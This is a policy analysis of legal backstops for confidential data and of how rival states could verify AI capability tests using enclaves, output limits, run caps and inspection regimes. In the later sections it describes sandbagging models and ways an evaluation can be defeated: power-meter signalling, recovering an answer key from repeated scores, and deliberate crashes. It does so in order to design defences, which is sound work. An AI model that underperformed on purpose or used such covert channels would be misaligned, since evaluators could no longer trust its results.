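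Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the judgment as confirming that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The case arose under a regulation for EU institutions, but the general data-protection law defines personal data the same way, so the reasoning should also apply to hospitals and banks. A company that receives only coded records might escape some duties if it has no realistic way to identify the patients. The hospital that holds the list of names would still have those duties, and it would have to tell patients about the company in advance.

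The ruling also softens the BIS warning to banks that encrypted records may still count as personal data if someone holds the key. Who holds the key matters, as does whether the recipient could get their help. Because this depends on the circumstances, a bank could not settle the question just by choosing stronger encryption.

### Prison for disclosing statistics

Researchers who misuse official statistics can lose their access and face criminal charges. Under section 39 of the UK's *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007*, anyone who unlawfully discloses personal information from the statistics authority can go to prison for up to two years. "Personal information" includes information about companies, and information whose subject a reader could identify by combining it with something already published, as in differencing.

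The economist who studies the minimum wage has to sign a declaration that she understands these rules before she can see the records. She commits no offence by publishing a table that exposes a firm if she reasonably believed that nobody could identify the firm from it. This protects honest mistakes, which Desai and colleagues found to be the most common kind of breach among academics. The threat of prison therefore does little to make a careless researcher more careful, so the office still has to check her tables.

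The US penalty is harsher, at up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. It applies to people who wilfully disclose confidential statistical information knowing that the law forbids it. Under the statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Confidential Information Protection*, a statistical agency may designate an outsider as its agent by contract, and the agent then faces the same penalties as an employee. A private company that tests an algorithm for a hospital has usually made no such commitment, so the hospital may have to rely on suing it.

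### Stolen secrets and reverse engineering

Trade-secret law protects the algorithm owner even against a thief who never signed a contract. The US statute, published in the World Intellectual Property Organization's legal database, sets a maximum of 10 years in prison for stealing a trade secret for commercial gain. The maximum rises to 15 years if the thief knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. An organisation that commits this second offence can be fined up to $10 million or three times what the secret is worth to it, whichever is greater. If the stolen weights would have cost the organisation $100 million to train, the fine could reach $300 million, compared with the $5,000 that the developer might get from its cloud provider. The fine would go to the government, not to the developer.

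The owner can also sue for damages. In extraordinary cases, a judge can order officers to seize the stolen material without warning the person who has it. The owner must show, among other things, that this person would probably ignore an ordinary court order, and must deposit money in case the seizure is wrongful. A hearing normally follows within seven days. Seizure could work well for a single stolen disk, but it is less useful for weights already copied to servers abroad.

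An owner can sue over a stolen model without publishing it. The owner has to explain what the thief took, but the statute requires courts to protect trade secrets during a case and lets the owner file a sealed explanation before a judge orders any disclosure. The judge and probably some of the other side's lawyers and experts will still learn more about the model.

Trade secret law is much weaker against someone who works out the secret by studying the product. The US definitions that Justia reproduces count theft, bribery and breaking a duty of secrecy as "improper means" of getting a trade secret, but not reverse engineering. The equivalent EU rule, in *Acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets*, allows people to study and test a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid legal duty not to acquire the secret.

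A hospital that submitted thousands of artificial patients to a sepsis model and reconstructed its weights from the answers might have broken no law, so the company that owns the model needs a licence that forbids this. AWS, for example, forbids customers to "reverse engineer, disassemble, or decompile" its own software, except where the law entitles them to. An AI evaluator should read such a clause carefully, because a broad version could also forbid legitimate tests for hidden weaknesses in the model or the enclave.

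### What backstops have done in practice

A legal backstop can deter cheating, help to detect it, compensate victims, or exclude cheaters from future access. It need not do all of these. For example, imprisoning an economist who revealed a firm's revenue would not repay the firm, and a hospital can refuse to work with a company again without proving any financial loss.

HHS has enforced the rule on business associate agreements. JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* mentions a settlement with a health organisation that had stored the records of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without such an agreement. The organisation was Oregon Health & Science University, which agreed in 2016 to pay $2.7 million and follow a three-year plan to improve its practices. The settlement also covered other failings, so it is unclear how much of the sum was for the missing agreement.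 The investigation began after the university reported the theft of laptops and a memory stick, and might never have happened without the duty to report breaches.

In January 2024 the FTC acted against X-Mode, a company that sold data on people's movements, for allegedly collecting and using the data without proper consent. According to Law360, the FTC's order banned X-Mode from using, selling or disclosing sensitive location data. X-Mode also had to delete its earlier location data and any products built from them, unless it got people's consent or made the data anonymous. The FTC imposed a similar deletion order on InMarket, a marketing company, the same month.

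An order to delete a model could hurt an AI developer more than a fine would. If the developer trained the model on patient records it was allowed to use only for testing, it would keep the benefit even after deleting the records, because the model would already have learned from them. Deleting the model would remove most of that benefit, but the regulator would need to check that no copy survived, which is difficult when the file fits on a memory stick.

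Compensation is less common and usually modest. The online therapy company BetterHelp agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million to customers after the FTC accused it of sharing their health information with advertisers. Divided among several hundred thousand people, that is a small amount each, and no payment can make the information secret again. Nor can payment restore the secrecy of published test questions, although an evaluator could recover the cost of writing new ones.

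Deterrence is the hardest effect to demonstrate. Statistical offices report very few breaches, but fear of prison is only one possible reason. Prosecutions of researchers under the UK and US provisions seem to be very rare, so losing access to the data is probably the more credible threat to most academics.

None of these cases involved an enclave, and there seems to be no public example of a penalty for misusing one. But few valuable models have been tested in enclaves so far, so the absence of penalties is weak evidence of how honest participants would be if such tests became routine.

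### Can an enclave replace the contract?

Some designers of enclave systems argue that their technology makes trust between the participants unnecessary. A company uses a machine that prevents it from looking at a hospital's records, rather than promising not to look. This is an advantage because a promise doesn't prevent accidents. Trask and colleagues make the same case for AI tests. They cite a study that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions, and argue that contracts and promises not to keep logs may fail to prevent such leaks.

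Legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck in the Gemini pilot. Later tests should be quicker, but BeeKeeperAI, which has more experience, claims to make approvals only 60 to 70% easier for hospitals.

The law requires some of that work. The Oregon university needed a signed agreement with its cloud company whether or not the company could read the files. A better enclave would not have removed this requirement, which only HHS or Congress could change.

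An enclave probably lets the parties shorten the contract's clauses on who may look at the data. But they also have to agree on which software version the enclave will run, who may switch it off, what happens to the results if researchers later find a flaw in the chip, and who pays if the test has to be repeated. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI also had to agree to go ahead despite the code that it could neither read nor check against the allowlist.

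## What changes when the parties are rival states

The seven cases handle code approval, outputs, the machine and cheats in very different ways.

| Case | Who approves the code | What may leave | Who runs the machine | What happens to a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tests on EscrowAI | The hospital approves the project, but nobody there reads the code | A report in an agreed form | Microsoft's cloud, in the hospital's account | A lawsuit |
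| Advertising clean rooms | Software, or the data's owner | Totals, lists of people or model results | The provider, such as AWS or Google | A lawsuit, or action by a regulator |
| Statistical research centres | Usually nobody | Results that staff have checked | The statistical office | Loss of access, or prison |
| OpenSAFELY | Nobody in advance, but researchers must publish the code later | Tables and graphs that two people have checked | The company that stores the records | Loss of access, and liability for the employer |
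| Clean teams in mergers | There is no code, but each side approves the other's readers | Summaries that a lawyer has cleared | Nobody, since people read the documents | Fines and lawsuits |
| Banks on COSMIC | There is no secret code | Details of customers who show enough warning signs | Singapore's financial regulator | Punishment by the regulator |
| The Gemini pilot | Both sides, although Google hid part of its code | The model's answers, to the evaluator | Google | Whatever the unpublished agreements provide |

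Everything in the last column depends on an authority that can punish cheating, such as a court, a regulator or an office that can withdraw access. Two rival states have no such authority above them. They can also spend far more on cheating than a company that sells hospital software.

Suppose State A and State B agree that neither will release an AI model that correctly answers more than 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about making biological weapons. State A has a new model but won't hand over the weights. State B has written the questions and won't show them, because a good set would reveal how much its experts know. At the end, State B has to believe that the reported score is no lower than the true one, and State A has to believe that it is no higher.

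Hiding the questions helps less here than in the commercial cases. It stops a company selling a sepsis model from raising its score by memorising the answers. But State A wants a low score, and a model can give wrong answers even if it hasn't seen the questions before the test.

State B could cheat too, by filling the test with textbook questions that any decent model would get right. State A can't see the questions, but it could insist that an old, public model take the same test. If that model also scores above 700, the questions are too easy.

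### Reading the other side's code

State A's program runs the model, and State B's program supplies the questions and scores the answers. The states could read both programs in full, read neither and restrict what information leaves, or read part of the code and constrain the rest.

Letting reviewers read all the code works for the marking program, which can be short and need not contain the questions, but in State A's program it would expose years of engineering work. State B would send the reviewers who could learn the most from that work, and they would remember what they read. State A could also assign a whole team to hide a flaw like the XZ Utils backdoor, which the reviewers might miss. Even a perfect review of the code would not reveal what State A had trained the model to do, because that is in the weights.

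An AI model could do the reading instead, report only whether it found a leak, and keep no memory of the code. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest this kind of review and an "evaluations bot" that both sides build together. They add that such systems would need to be competent, trustworthy and hard for an adversary to fool. Two rivals would first have to agree on a model they both trusted.

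If neither side reads the other's code, protection depends on limiting what can leave the machine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could protect State A from secret tests, even if State A doesn't understand them. State A confirms that the tests can output only a tiny amount of information, such as a pass or a fail. A program that both sides have approved lets the tests question the model but not read its individual weights.

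But a state would look for other ways to get data out. If State A ran the building, its hidden code could run heavy calculations to signal a 1 and pause to signal a 0, while a technician watched the power meter. At one signal a second, an hour's test would leak 3,600 bits, enough for about 450 characters of State B's questions. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, warn that checking the transmitted data afterwards cannot close timing and other physical channels.

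The two states could read part of the code and constrain the rest with an allowlist like the one Trask and colleagues proposed for the Gemini pilot. State A could still send its power signal using only permitted multiplications, and it would also put its attack in any code exempt from the list. AVERI accepted some exempt code, but State B should not. State A has the resources to rewrite such code with permitted operations, and a slow model is acceptable in a one-off test. State B would then need evidence that the rewritten model gave the same answers as the original.

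Rivals would probably have to combine these methods. Both states would read the whole marking program, State A's hidden code could use only listed operations, and the only output would be a pass or a fail. The machine would be in a shielded room where neither side could measure its power use. These measures would still not expose a model that was failing on purpose.

### What repeated scores give away

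A score out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. This is probably harmless for a single run.

Now suppose State A sees every score and may keep submitting slightly different models. On the first run, the model answers normally. On the second, hidden code reverses its answer to question 1. If the score rises by one, the original answer was wrong, and if it falls by one, the original answer was right. After 1,000 reruns, each reversing the answer to a different question, State A has the whole answer key without having read any of the questions. It can then build a model that gets whatever score State A chooses, including a plausible one such as 560.

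A better attacker would reverse many answers at once. A method that mathematicians devised in the 1960s for a puzzle about counterfeit coins would recover the key in about 256 runs. State B could shuffle the questions before each run, but hidden code could recognise them by their wording instead of their position.

The code could also use its scores to send out the questions themselves. If there are $R$ runs and each has $K$ possible results, the results can carry at most

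$$R\log_2 K \text{ bits}.$$

A thousand exact scores could carry about 10,000 bits, or 200 words of text. Reporting only pass or fail would cut this to 1,000 bits, about 125 characters. But 20 exact scores carry only 200 bits, a fifth as much as 1,000 pass-or-fail results. Limiting the number of runs therefore matters as much as the form of the result.

The limit on runs has to apply to State A as a whole rather than to each model, because changing one weight makes a new model. It should also count runs that crash. Otherwise State A could make its code crash on purpose and learn something about the questions without using up a run.

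### What full answers give away

State B would learn more from written answers than from a score, as AVERI did. But it could also use the answers to train its own model, a form of copying called distillation. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have copied its models this way. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites this case and rates the risk of model theft as medium even for evaluators who can only ask questions.

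State B could not reproduce State A's whole model from a thousand answers, but it could use them to improve its own model considerably. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues roughly doubled an open model's score on a hard mathematics contest by training it on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. In a weapons test, the answers might also be dangerous in themselves, because if State A's model could explain how to make a biological weapon, State B would receive the explanation.

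Some evaluators also want the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, because these make results more precise. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator can use these probabilities to work out a model's size and part of its design. State A would want to withhold them and have the written answers graded inside the machine.

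### Whether State A brought the right model

State A could submit a weak model for the test and use a strong one at home. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart propose running both the test and the deployed model in enclaves, which would sign fingerprints of the weights and code for an inspector to compare. In November 2024 they thought this was one to four years away. They considered it solved in principle but were unsure that existing chips were secure enough.

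The companies' current services don't offer this proof. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four AI vendors and found that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any service that runs their models in an enclave for customers, and that Google does not offer one for Gemini through Vertex AI. Nvidia's chips support enclaves, but none of the four vendors makes that feature available to customers.

A fingerprint match also fails after even the smallest update to a model. Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-proof record of changes, which could show that the deployed model differs only slightly from the tested one. But a small change can remove a model's safeguards, so State B would want a new test after any retraining.

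None of this helps if State A runs a second model it never mentions. Baker and colleagues split the problem into four tasks. State B has to check that State A described its models truthfully, that those models meet the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. The Gemini pilot dealt only with the second task.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device for the third. It sits where a data centre connects to the outside world and sends State B a fingerprint of everything that passes. State B can later pick a fingerprint and demand the original data, which State A delivers to a secure facility for checking. If State A has falsified a fraction $p$ of the records, $k$ random checks will catch it with probability

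$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With one false record in 1,000, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching at least one.

Neither state has to trust a chip that the other made. A passive splitter in the optical cable lets State A see exactly what State B receives, and the two states generate random numbers together. This setup can't stop a secret computing job whose results stay inside the building, and guards would have to make sure that no other cable or transmitter led out.

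### A model that fails on purpose

State A could bring the right model but have trained it to hide its knowledge of weapons. An advanced model might do this without being told to. Scher and Thiergart write that it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced model has performed as well as it can.

Crude attempts to make a model underperform would be easy to spot. Guessing on 1,000 yes-or-no questions gives about 500 right answers, so a model that got only 300 right would have to know many of the answers to avoid them. State A would therefore train its model to guess instead.

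Further training can sometimes restore a hidden ability. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues made models that concealed a skill unless the prompt contained a password. They found that training on a few good examples was often enough to restore the skill without the password. State B could retrain a copy of the model inside the enclave and compare its scores before and after. The enclave could then delete the copy.

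If a test involved training the model, State A would have to let State B's code change the model's weights, which Hurel and colleagues rate as the riskiest kind of access. State A would also have to be sure that the training had revealed an existing skill rather than taught a new one. Scher and Thiergart think enclaves could support such tests, but warn that specifying which code to allow would be very complicated.

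Unlike commercial evaluators, states can use their intelligence agencies to look for signs that the other side is using a far better model than the one it submitted. This works best for models that change the economy or appear on a battlefield. Scher and Thiergart expect it to work badly for models that do AI research or break into computer networks.

### Somewhere to run the test

A neutral body that both states trusted could run the whole test and report only the result. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues consider such a body extremely hard to find or create (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025). They and other researchers have looked for machines or buildings that could replace it.

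The cheapest option is to use the enclaves in existing AI chips. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that these are probably good enough for commercial models and other work of low or medium sensitivity. He would not rely on them for state secrets, because their makers did not design them to withstand attacks by a great power. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

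A small data centre that both sides guard would need far fewer secure chips. In Baker and colleagues' version, State B supplies, secures and operates the computers. Someone State A trusts controls the room around them, blocks cables and radio signals, watches the screens and searches people as they leave. State B can then be confident that the computers work as intended, and State A can be confident that its model's weights stay inside. If the model normally runs on different chips, State A's engineers would have to convert the code.

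Petrie and colleagues would instead build the neutral party into the hardware. They propose putting AI chips in a tamper-proof box with a second processor, which reads everything that goes in or out and signs statements about it. If anyone tries to open the box, it erases its secret keys. Both states could inspect the published design, but they would also have to monitor the factories. Cankaya and colleagues designed their device to avoid relying on a shared chip, because it is hard to get both sides to trust the same one. They accept that transparent designs and supply chains could make that possible.

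| Proposal | How ready it is |
|---|---|
| Enclaves in existing chips | Usable now for less sensitive work, according to Harack |
| A jointly guarded data centre | Not yet built. Harack's 2025 report with other researchers allows a few years of serious work |
| Tamper-proof boxes for AI chips | Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version within two years. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to be less secure |
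| A fingerprinting device for data centres | A design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months |

Harack, Trager and colleagues give the broadest estimate in their 2025 report, *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Nobody had yet built or attacked the systems this forecast depends on, and the first determined attempts to break them could easily add years to the timeline.

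### Substitutes for a court

In a project supported by Google, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and recommended a contractual safeguard for every risk they listed, such as a duty to destroy data or report a breach. Their controls assume a contract or memorandum between the two sides, and the report leaves out government regulators. It also names state-sponsored attackers as a main threat in almost every category. In a test between rival states, the evaluator itself would be the state-sponsored attacker, and it would have little to fear from breaking a contract.

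Reciprocity could replace some of this. If the two states tested each other's models on the same day, each would have secrets at risk in the other's hands. A state that caught the other cheating could stop complying too. Baker and colleagues also list sanctions, export controls and even military attacks. Carrying these out would hurt both sides, so they work best as threats.

The threat of losing access deters cheating only if the cheat expects to be caught. A state that copied the model weights unnoticed would lose nothing. If the victim did find out, it could refuse all future tests, but it could not get the weights back. Suspending access therefore works better against academics, who need the data again next year, than against a state that already has the weights.

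Many suspicious events would also be ambiguous. If the power fails halfway through State A's test, State B can't tell an accident from sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating in steps, starting with a request for an explanation, followed by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of some computers, and partial penalties. They also note that nuclear inspectors may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. An AI treaty could likewise count a test as failed if State A interrupted it without a good explanation.

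A treaty body could make such decisions less dependent on the two rivals. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews each of the nuclear agency's tools for use in AI agreements. The IAEA can detect violations but does not punish them. It refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has more rules about confidentiality because its inspectors visit factories with legitimate secrets. Its confidentiality annex requires them to sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave the job. If one member demands a short-notice inspection of another, the inspected state may cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking whether certain listed chemicals are present, which is much like reporting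 only a pass or a fail.

If an inspector leaks a secret, the organisation's director-general can discipline them and, for a serious breach, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission hears disputes between the organisation and a member state. But the annex frees the organisation from liability for leaks by its staff, so the victim can't get compensation from it. The rules are also much stricter for inspectors than for a government that receives the stolen information.

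The Chemical Weapons Convention has a mixed record on enforcement. No member requested one of the short-notice inspections it allows in its first 25 years. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote, after investigators had concluded that its air force used chemical weapons. That is a mild penalty for a grave violation, and a state that had stolen a leading AI model might willingly accept it.

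### Rivals and allies

The commercial cases could badly mislead rival governments. They mostly show that people who want a project to succeed can avoid accidents. Much of what the parties risked, such as test prompts, was also replaceable, unlike what State B's scientists know about weapons. Years of smooth commercial tests could persuade a government to put such secrets into a machine that no capable attacker had ever tried to breach.

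Allied states have more reason than rivals to begin with the commercial methods. Many already buy the same chips and have agreements on handling each other's classified information. Their governments also have some experience testing models. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The Singapore institute has tested an American company's model on secret questions in an enclave. Harack argues that governments and companies could use the method rehearsed in 2024 at scale today.

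Rival states would not have to wait for a global regulator, which Tlaie and Farrell (2025) think may be unrealistic in the near future. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, they propose starting with guidelines, shared technical standards and national bodies that accredit evaluators, with agreements between two or more countries to support them.

Allies spy on each other too, so their first tests should use commercial models and questions whose loss would do little harm. They should then agree to try to steal each other's secrets and publish which methods worked. Baker and colleagues call for such pilots and staged attacks, and allies can run them with much less fear of the result. Rivals could later adopt the same rules on run limits, crashed tests and who sees the score. They would still need different hardware, because State B has little reason to trust chips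 that State A or its allies designed.
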